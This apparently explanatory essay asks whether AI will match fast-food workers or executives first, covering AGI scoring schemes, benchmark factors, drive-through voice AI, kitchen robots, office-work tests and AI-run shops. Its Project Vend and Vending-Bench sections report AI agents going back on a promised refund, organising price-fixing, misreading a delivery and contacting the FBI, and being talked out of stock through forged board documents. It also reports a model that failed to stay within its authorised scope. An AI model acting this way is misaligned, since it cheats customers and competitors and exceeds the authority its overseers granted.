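One remedy is to test those abilities directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

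Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each ten points and divided the points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for finding a hidden rule, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. The tasks are described with examples rather than set as a fixed list of questions, so a grader can reword the examples in case a model has learned the published ones. Anyone can grade the answers by hand, but two graders may disagree.

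| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip around a few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
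| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored seven points for reasoning, up from zero, but still scored zero for storing new memories. Some of the other scores also include zeros for individual skills. Neither model got any of the four points for recalling facts without inventing them, and GPT-5 got none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube.

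This method tests each broad ability separately, so it doesn't need the abilities to correlate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, notes that the list of abilities also comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the ones at which a favoured model fails. The review criticizes the definition for not specifying whether a model can qualify if it performs only when prompted. This matters for executive roles, because executives spend much of their time deciding what needs doing.

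GPT-5's total still doesn't show where it would rank among people, because it is a share of the available points, and 100 stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many graduates haven't. A fast-food worker who never studied calculus would lose points in mathematics but presumably get all ten for storing memories. That worker and a machine could have the same total with very different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict which jobs machines will take over.

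Later models don't seem to have official scores. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original table to represent a machine's abilities. Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, has put the chance of a score of 95 or more at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of the remaining improvement to come from ordinary research and engineering.

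After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president and the head of the chip-maker Nvidia both said they thought AGI had been reached. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. It compares Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and finds that nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities they cover.

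### The choice of weights

Most published objections to the score concern how it combines the ten abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next could be generally intelligent. Under equal weighting, being unable to form any memories lowers a system's score by only ten points out of a hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point and say that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

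*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a severe weakness drags down the whole result. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. If it gained one point for storing memories, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49 per cent, while its plain average would rise from 57 to 58 per cent. A forecaster would draw very different conclusions from the two measures, although the improvement is the same.

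The ten abilities also leave out the body. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has been extended to smell, touch and movement, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

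A disembodied system with perfect cognitive scores would get 50 per cent. No single weighting is right for every purpose. Someone who assembles burgers needs hands all day, while an executive could do much of the job by telephone, so predicting success at the two jobs would require different weights.

### A general factor among models

These weights would matter less if machines that were good at one thing were good at everything else, as people tend to be. Researchers have looked for this pattern by treating models' scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems for AI, like people's scores on tests.

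Machines have a stronger general factor than people do, as measured by the share of variance in test scores that it accounts for. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that it accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent for 19 models that had all been tested on the same five benchmarks.

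The size of the factor depends on how closely the tests correlate. If *K* tests all correlate equally, at *r*, the share of variance that the first factor explains is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Krakauer also looked at four benchmarks in successive groups of models. Among eight models from the year up to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90, which puts the factor's share at 92 per cent. Among the newest models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the average correlation was only 0.43 and the factor's share was 64 per cent. (The formula gives 57 per cent because it assumes the correlations are equal, and they weren't.) Models may be starting to specialize, but the newest group had only four members, so this is very weak evidence.

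Much of the general factor could come from release dates. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet are better at arithmetic, because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Models also differ in age. Suppose scores on each benchmark vary with an SD of 20 points because newer models are better, and with an SD of 10 for reasons specific to that benchmark. The benchmarks wouldn't correlate at all among models released in the same month, but across the whole sample they would correlate at 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. A general factor would then account for 84 per cent of the variance in five such benchmarks.

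Krakauer gives this as one of three reasons to expect high correlations. The other two are that developers train their models on much the same text and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac add that their benchmarks were rather alike, so they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. The factor may reflect what the models have learned more than how well they reason.

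The factor is still useful. A model that beats another on one benchmark will probably beat it on the next, and a forecaster who expects progress in mathematics should expect some in programming too. This supports the fast-food argument, since a general worker would take a very long time to arrive if machines progressed on one skill at a time. But the correlations cover only abilities that have benchmarks. They don't show that the factor is the same as the one found in people, or that it predicts holding a job. Psychologists know how well test scores predict people's job performance because they tested thousands of workers and then followed them at work. The equivalent for machines would be to put many models into the same jobs and see whether those with the highest factor scores did best.

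### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, turns this common pattern into a single number for each model. The difficulty is that few models have taken the same benchmarks. Old ones become too easy and testers stop using them, while the earliest models never took the new ones. Epoch deals with this by estimating a capability *C* for each model together with a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that

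expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The curve relating capability to expected score has the same shape as the one for chess ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, just as two chess players who never met can be compared through their opponents.

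GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index (plausible range 121 to 130), and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162 (159 to 166). The improvement is far too large to be noise. These scores aren't IQs, though, because no people took part and Epoch fixed the scale by setting one model at 130 and another at 150. The index therefore can't be used to rank either model against fast-food workers or executives.

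A summary of this kind also depends on which tests it includes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a rival index of nine tests, grouped under knowledge work, coding, science and "general". That selection would help a company choose a model to write software, but it includes little that tests whether a model can remember the everyday details a restaurant manager has to track, such as which fryer is broken.

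### An uneven profile

A machine has an uneven profile if its abilities lie far above the human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 had one, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable, but its profile seems to be uneven too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Its score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the set-up preserved its reasoning between moves. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an assessment by the consultancy Forrester, Astra can teach itself new skills, but only within one session.

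A system that scored 145 on reasoning and 55 on long-term memory, both on the IQ scale, would average 100. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, the difference between a person's two scores has an SD of 15 points, so a gap of 90 points in this direction is six SDs and would occur in about one person in a billion. Anyone told that this system has an IQ of 100 will therefore imagine a very different set of abilities.

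Suppose that working at the counter requires a score of at least 80 in both reasoning and memory, because the worker must learn the menu and remember what the manager said yesterday. Suppose also that the executive's job requires at least 110 in reasoning and 100 in memory. These thresholds are invented, and real jobs require much else.

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Average | Counter job | Executive job |
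|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 145 | 55 | 100 | No | No |
| With better reasoning | 190 | 55 | 122.5 | No | No |
| With better memory | 145 | 100 | 122.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A modest all-rounder | 95 | 90 | 92.5 | Yes | No |

Two of the four systems average 122.5, but one can do both jobs and the other can do neither. The all-rounder has the lowest average, but it can work at the counter, which the original system can't.

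An average would be a better guide if strengths could make up for weaknesses, and to some extent they can. Developers already compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it its earlier notes to reread or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. Both jobs depend on such experience, since a new employee at the counter is supposed to need less supervision in the second month than in the first.

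The third row of the table shows how the conclusion of the fast-food argument could still come true. Once the original system gets a better memory, it can do both jobs, because its reasoning was already good enough for the harder one. It would become capable of both at the same time because poor memory had held it back from both, not because the two human workers are close in ability. A machine that was weak at judging people or at manual work would become capable of the two jobs at different times, and might well manage the executive's first.

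## Observation: machines in fast-food, office and management work

An employer can learn more about a machine by giving it a job than by giving it an IQ test. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a blog post by amistrongeryet from the time of GPT-4, suggests making this the standard. By that standard, a machine reaches human level at a task when employers stop paying people to do it. The machine has to compete with the people who normally do the task, and they are usually better at it than the average person because they have talent or years of practice.

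According to the post, this standard has drawbacks. Employers can be slow to adopt a machine that works, laws may require a licensed human, and a cheap machine can replace people even though it does worse work. But a machine at work has to handle whatever the job involves, including the parts nobody thought to test.

### Taking the order

Fast-food companies have automated order-taking at the drive-through more than most other tasks. The task is harder than it looks because customers speak over engine noise, change their minds and ask for a burger without onions. McDonald's began testing an automated system with IBM in 2021 and had it in more than 100 restaurants when it ended the trial in 2024, according to Inc. Russia. The orders that made the trial notorious included 260 chicken nuggets and ice cream topped with bacon, according to Popular Science's *AI is coming to a Taco Bell drive-thru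 near you*. Taco Bell's system accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water (McGraw Hill, *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru*, 2025), which an employee on a first shift would have questioned.

People share videos of the worst mistakes, so the videos show little about how often the machines fail. Intouch Insight, a market-research company, measures this by sending paid shoppers to restaurants. In 2025, 83 per cent of the orders its shoppers placed with AI were accurate, compared with 87 per cent across the whole study, according to Restaurant Dive. When employees stepped in to help the AI, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, according to MediaPost.

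By the summer of 2026 the difference had disappeared. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covers 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were supposed to be using voice AI. Accuracy on these visits was 90.8 per cent, against 89.3 per cent in the main study of 13 chains. With 120 visits, chance could easily move the first figure by five points in either direction, so the machines were roughly level with staff rather than ahead of them. The figure also includes kitchen mistakes, such as packing coleslaw instead of fries, even when the order was taken correctly.

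The AI took at least part of the order on 92 of the 120 visits, and completed 77 of those orders without help. Employees took over the other 15, or 16 per cent. The year before, the figure was 22 per cent (Intouch Insight, 2025). The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, an article very favourable to the company that supplies Bojangles, gives the 2025 rates as 3 per cent at Bojangles, 30 per cent at Taco Bell and 33 per cent at Wendy's. Burger King replaced Bojangles in the 2026 sample, so the improvement at the other chains may be larger than the overall fall from 22 to 16 per cent.

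PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*, citing a trade magazine's report on the same three chains, gives a much lower success rate, with 40 per cent of AI orders completed without an employee, double the share the year before. The two sets of figures can't be based on the same definition of an unaided order. Both show improvement, but they would lead to very different estimates of how many staff a restaurant still needs.

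The machines have one clear advantage over people, which is that they suggest extra items more often. They did so on 79.2 per cent of visits, 20 percentage points more than staff at the same chains. But they saved no time, and nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order.

Taco Bell now has voice AI in more than 890 restaurants, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. McDonald's is trying again, this time with Google's technology, and plans to start a US rollout in 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* reports the company's unaudited claims that the new system is more than 90 per cent accurate and will free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week. If a drive-through is open 18 hours a day, somebody has to be available to take orders for 126 hours a week, so 50 hours is less than half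 of the time needed for that one position.

Some chains hold back for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Burger King is still testing AI ordering at 50 to 70 restaurants, and one of its executives said that some customers drive off because they "don't want to talk to a bot", according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend* reports that Chick-fil-A has declined to use voice AI at all. Hong (2026), in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, notes that about 80 per cent of consumers in one survey preferred a human order taker, though the share preferring AI rose by more than four points in a single quarter. How many restaurants use a machine depends on customers' tastes as well as on what the machine can do.

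Upset customers remain a job for people. Hong quotes the sociologist Jerry Jacobs, who suggests that AI could take the routine orders while employees greet customers and sort out problems. Friendliness matters a great deal commercially: in Intouch Insight's main study, 98.6 per cent of shoppers were satisfied when the service was friendly and only 26.8 per cent when it wasn't. (A shopper who has already had a bad visit may of course be less inclined to call the staff friendly.)

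### Cooking, assembling and cleaning

Some kitchen machines are already far faster than people. One built for the restaurant company Wonder makes 500 burrito bowls, salads and poke bowls an hour, while a worker makes 30 to 45, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). The machine is at least eleven times as fast as the worker, a much larger gap than between a good cook and a bad one. Wonder plans to install 50 to 100 of them in 2027.

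A machine like this is specialised for one kind of meal, while a cook who finishes the bowls can also unload a delivery, notice that the lettuce has gone brown and wipe down the counter. Engineers can also separate frying from the rest of the kitchen's work. Miso Robotics (2026) says in a press release that its robot Flippy has fried more than five million baskets of food and is entering its seventh US state. Chef Robotics counts 120 million servings handled by its robot arms in food factories, but PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* explains that each "serving" is one portion dropped into a tray, so a single meal can count several times.

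Robot companies have repeatedly failed in the pizza business. Zume raised more than $450 million and closed. Picnic's supplier shut down in May 2026, leaving a Seattle restaurant owner with about $160,000 worth of equipment and nobody to repair it, according to Digital Trends' *The robo pizza chefs aren't doing okay*. The machines had been useful to him at a baseball stadium, where two people could do work that normally takes about ten, and the others could serve customers. But robots can put ingredients in the wrong place, people already make pizza very efficiently, and the savings have to cover a high purchase price and a lot of maintenance. Only 9 per cent of American restaurant operators planned to invest in robots in 2025.

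A humanoid robot might avoid the need for a new machine for every dish. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, describes a single-take video in which one makes a burger from start to finish and then tidies the kitchen. The video comes from the robot's maker, runs at four times normal speed, and doesn't show how many attempts came before this success. So the robot can apparently do something close to the whole task, slowly, at least once, but a restaurant needs it done hundreds of times a day at a cook's pace, next to other people and hot oil.

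### Moravec's paradox

Machines can pass mathematics exams but are still bad at making pizza. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. His explanation was that evolution has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not very good at it.

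In a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, where both then worked, Erdil and Barnett also argued that if people differ very little at some skill, evolution has probably optimised it, and human competence should be hard for machines to reach. Barnett's example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most adults can do, though some are faster. In chess, by contrast, the human range is wide. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed something like 100,000 times more computing power, counting improvements in software, to get from an ordinary club player's level to the world champion's. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, which suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess and that a beginner's level is easy for a machine to beat.

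This is a problem for the fast-food argument, which takes the narrowness of the human range as a sign that machines will cross it quickly. That may be right for furniture, since a robot that assembles a wardrobe as well as a clumsy adult may soon do it as well as anyone. But the same narrowness suggests that the robot will take a long time to match the clumsy adult. Machines would then be late to acquire the skills that everyone working at a fast-food counter has, and would perhaps acquire some of the skills that companies pay executives for earlier.

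Erdil calls this a tendency with counterexamples, and some of them are large. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet machines overtook a trained person at labelling photographs in 2015. Nearly everyone can understand speech, and machines now do it about as well as staff at a noisy drive-through. The supply of data explains these cases better, because the internet contains enormous numbers of labelled pictures and recorded sentences but almost no record of how hard a cook presses on a tomato. If missing data is the main obstacle, robot companies might collect enough within a few years, but there is less reason to expect such quick progress if the obstacle is that evolution has had much longer to refine physical skills.

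Erdil applied the paradox to planning and common sense as well as manual skill. He said that in about five years, models had gone from being worse than nearly all human programmers to being among the best in programming contests, while their ability to carry out simple plans had improved much more slowly. Anthropic's Claude took around 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a stuck player exactly what to do. Barnett had found that OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, got stuck in loops on pages where it couldn't find the right button. Both examples illustrate the gap between knowing what to do and doing it, but they are weaker evidence of its present size because they date from early 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since then.

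### Two tests of office work

Office work requires little physical skill beyond typing, so machines should have a better chance at it, given Moravec's paradox. But the two best-known tests of paid office work gave almost opposite results within a month of each other in autumn 2025.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on the kind of work that professionals hand to a boss or client, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales forecast. Experienced people in 44 occupations based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation compared the machine's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to what the freelancer delivered.

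| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Time a person needs | About 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Typical product | Document, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, game or architectural plan |
| A machine succeeds if | An expert rates its work as good as a professional's, or better | A client would accept the whole project |
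| Best score at launch | 48 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

Scores on GDPval then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 the following March. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the end of 2025, scored only 3.75 per cent. Newer models have since improved greatly on almost every test, so that score does not describe the models now on sale.

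The results differ partly because the tests call for different products. Language models work naturally in text, and a GDPval task usually ends in something made of text and numbers. Many of the freelance projects required the machine to use design software and then look at the result. The machine's work was of poor quality in nearly half the projects and incomplete in over a third, and in about a sixth the files were corrupt or unusable, with some projects failing in several ways.

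Longer projects also give a machine more chances to fail, as in the O-ring model of production. A machine that does each of ten parts acceptably 70 per cent of the time would get all ten right in only 2.8 per cent of projects, if its failures are independent. Two experts could therefore rate the same machine very differently if one judged it on single parts and the other on whole projects.

GDPval also gives the machine a large advantage that it would not have as an employee. Each task comes with full instructions and the relevant files, and the machine has one attempt at a defined product. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the instructions so that it had to work out more of the context itself. The amistrongeryet post gives a good example of a decision that needs context: how to change a company's product plan the day after a competitor's announcement. Someone who has worked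 at the company for two years knows which customers will care and which engineers are already overworked. Executives spend much of their time on such decisions, without being given the relevant files.

Average scores also don't show how bad the failures are. OpenAI's researchers classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning they could have done serious harm if used, for instance by giving a wrong diagnosis. A consultant who recommended fraud once a year would lose the job even if most of their reports were excellent.

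### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure that shows how much reliability matters. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each AI model completes. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR fits a curve of this form:

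chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long a person takes, *k* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, meaning that it could do about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. Extending the same curve to a 99 per cent success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, because METR has too few very short tasks to check it and the curve may have the wrong shape at that end. But many jobs require about 99 per cent reliability, and a 50 per cent horizon greatly overstates how close a machine is to doing them.

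Newer models have much longer horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the Mythos figure shows only that the model is near or beyond that limit. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

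Models may need only a little over a year to go from doing a task half the time to doing it four times in five. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was almost eleven times its 80 per cent horizon, a gap that would take about three and a half doublings to close at that pace. Erdil complained in 2025 that there was no clear trend in models' ability to act on plans, but METR's figures have since shown one, at least for software.

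Software tasks suit this kind of measurement because a program can check the answer. METR also usually times people who are new to the project, so a task that takes them four hours might take one hour for an employee who knows the code. For these reasons, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a machine can replace an employee for two working days.

### A machine in charge of a shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was mainly a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, had the same responsibilities as a kiosk owner. It chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over an office messaging system and asked people from the company Andon Labs to do the physical work.

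Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Over about a month, the business's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

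Most of these failures don't show a lack of the intelligence that IQ tests measure. Claudius could easily have solved a written problem about the profit on an item that costs $15 and sells for $100, yet it passed up a $100 offer that a kiosk owner with average test scores would have taken. Anthropic put much of the blame on missing tools and on the model's training to be helpful, which made it too willing to please customers.

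In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better record-keeping tools and a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Seymour Cash contributed less than one might expect. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but when Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Seymour Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thought that requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price had helped more.

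Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, allows the same kind of test to be run repeatedly. An AI model runs a vending business that starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. In the first version, from February 2025, the best model finished with an average of $2,218 over five attempts, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. In its worst attempt, the same model finished with $476, less than it started with. In one run, the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, failed to stock the vending machine, decided to close the business and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

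In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000. The models could now stay in business for a year, an important improvement, but they made only a small part of the money available. Opus 4.6 also earned some of its profit in ways that would worry an employer. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and in a version with several competing machines it organised price-fixing.

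A study of a larger imaginary company found a similar mixture of skill and fragility. Mudassir and colleagues, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), had 344 people and GPT-4o each play the head of a car-maker in a simulation. GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, including profit and market share, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had optimised the company for normal conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. The human players were mostly students, not heads of real car-makers, and a simulation comes with a list of the decisions that matter, which the head of a real company doesn't have.

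### Memory, accountability and authority

A chief executive has to remember why the board rejected a plan in March and what the sales director promised in return for accepting the new one. A longer memory alone may not be enough for a machine to do this job. In the first Vending-Bench study, models' breakdowns did not cluster around the point where they ran out of room for earlier messages, but more often began when a model misinterpreted its situation and kept acting on the mistake. Notes and databases helped Claudius in its second phase, but a machine also has to detect errors in its notes.

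Accountability is a different kind of obstacle, because better engineering doesn't remove it. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be natural persons. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. When a company delegates a decision to a machine, somebody else is still accountable for it and so has a reason to check the machine's work, which takes time and limits how much the company saves. A restaurant is likewise liable if a robot undercooks the chicken, but checking whether chicken is cooked takes less time than reviewing a merger.

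Managers also have to stay within their authority. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested this when their newsroom hosted a version of the Anthropic shop. They persuaded Claudius to give away nearly everything, including a games console, and used forged board documents to suspend the AI chief executive's powers. An experienced manager would have checked the documents with a member of the board.

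Machines can also exceed their authority without deceiving anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A machine with this fault would usually do little damage in a fast-food job, because it would control very little. An executive can sign contracts, move money and give orders to thousands of people. A company would therefore want much stronger evidence of restraint before making a machine an executive, even if the machine was clever enough for both jobs. More intelligence might make the fault more dangerous.

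### When more intelligence stops helping

Even a perfectly reliable machine executive would depend on trucks, ovens and people. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build an economic model around this limit. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people or machines can do entirely at a distance, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as cooking. Their formula for total output is

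*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *P* is the output of physical work, *I* is the output of intelligence work, and *τ* is the weight on the physical side. The number *ρ* determines how well one can replace the other. When it is negative, each needs the other, as a kitchen needs both a recipe and a cook.

Kording and Marinescu set *τ* at 0.2 and *ρ* at about −0.67. Suppose *P* and *I* both start at 1, which makes output 1, and only *I* grows. Output rises to 4.4 when intelligence work has grown tenfold, 8.7 at a hundredfold and 10.5 at a thousandfold. It never exceeds 11.2, however large *I* becomes. They call this levelling-off intelligence saturation.

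In their account, the physical side grows slowly because its tools get cheaper slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. The price of getting an AI model to do a given task has been halving about every six months, a rate that would bring the same fivefold fall in 14 months. Companies would therefore automate intelligence work first, and people would move into physical work. In the main simulation, which holds the amount of AI and machinery fixed, wages rise as automation spreads, then fall because so many workers end up competing for the physical jobs. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off without falling.

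Kording and Marinescu's account implies the opposite of the fast-food argument. The office manager's job would disappear before the cook's, and former managers might apply for kitchen jobs.

The model's results depend on parameters whose values are uncertain. Nobody has measured *ρ* directly, so Kording and Marinescu take a value from research on how factories substitute machines for workers. They chose *τ* for illustration, and using a weight of 0.35, which they also try, lowers the ceiling from 11.2 to 4.8. If *ρ* were 0.5 instead of −0.67, intelligence could replace physical work fairly well, there would be no ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in *I* would raise output about 650-fold.

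Some of their supporting evidence is also weak. Finnish data don't reproduce the Swedish plateau in cognitive ability among top earners. A Danish study found that office chatbots saved workers about 3 per cent of their time, but those were early chatbots that answered questions. An agent that does the work itself could have a much larger effect.

People who expect faster change mostly dispute that *P* will stay nearly fixed. The model's ceiling is proportional to *P*, so doubling the amount of physical work doubles the ceiling. Barnett expects most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary cognitive and physical tasks across the economy, rather than from brilliant research. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that AI would first direct human workers to do physical jobs more productively and then run factories in which robots build more robots. Intelligence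 would then increase physical capacity rather than being limited by its current level, much as Wonder's machine makes 500 bowls an hour because engineers designed a better way to fill a bowl.

Robots that build robots still need mines, power stations and permits, and existing factories have to make the first generation. The restaurant industry gives some reason for caution, since its robot companies have reached only a small share of kitchens after ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars. But they mostly used machines that couldn't interpret what was in front of them. If the newest models can do that, the earlier failures are a poor guide to the next ten years. The two sides disagree about how fast *P* can grow, which a forecaster could track directly by counting the robots in use and recording their prices.

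### Whether machines climb the job ladder from the bottom

People usually do a junior job before they become managers, but fast-food companies are giving machines supervisory work while people still do many of the junior jobs. Burger King's AI headset assistant, Patty, coaches employees and listens for key words as one signal of how friendly they are, Fortune (2026) reports, while people still take the orders in most of the chain's restaurants. Coaching staff and monitoring service are parts of a shift manager's job. The new McDonald's system will also track stock, monitor equipment and weigh finished bags to catch missing items. These are supervisory tasks, and McDonald's is introducing them along with order-taking while people continue to make the burgers.

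Data on AI use show the same pattern. Kording and Marinescu cite records from Anthropic and Microsoft in which people used AI tools less in food preparation than in desk-based occupations. These records cover only chatbots and similar assistants, so they omit fryer robots, but so far kitchens with robots are far fewer than people who ask a model to draft a report.

Machines have taken on parts of the cashier's, the analyst's and the manager's work, rather than starting at the top or the bottom of the job ladder. In the cases here, a person nearly always remains responsible for the whole job. Machines do best at tasks with clear instructions and a result that somebody can check quickly. Taking an order and drafting a sales forecast both fit that description, although the first is at the bottom of the ladder and the second is some way up. Cleaning a kitchen after closing, calming a furious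 customer and deciding whether to buy a competitor fit it badly.

The order of jobs on the human ladder depends on how many people can do each job, how long it takes them to learn and how much damage they could do in it. Only the last factor obviously applies to machines. A restaurant company might therefore have software that plans next month's menu and staffing well before it has a robot that can close up for the night unsupervised.
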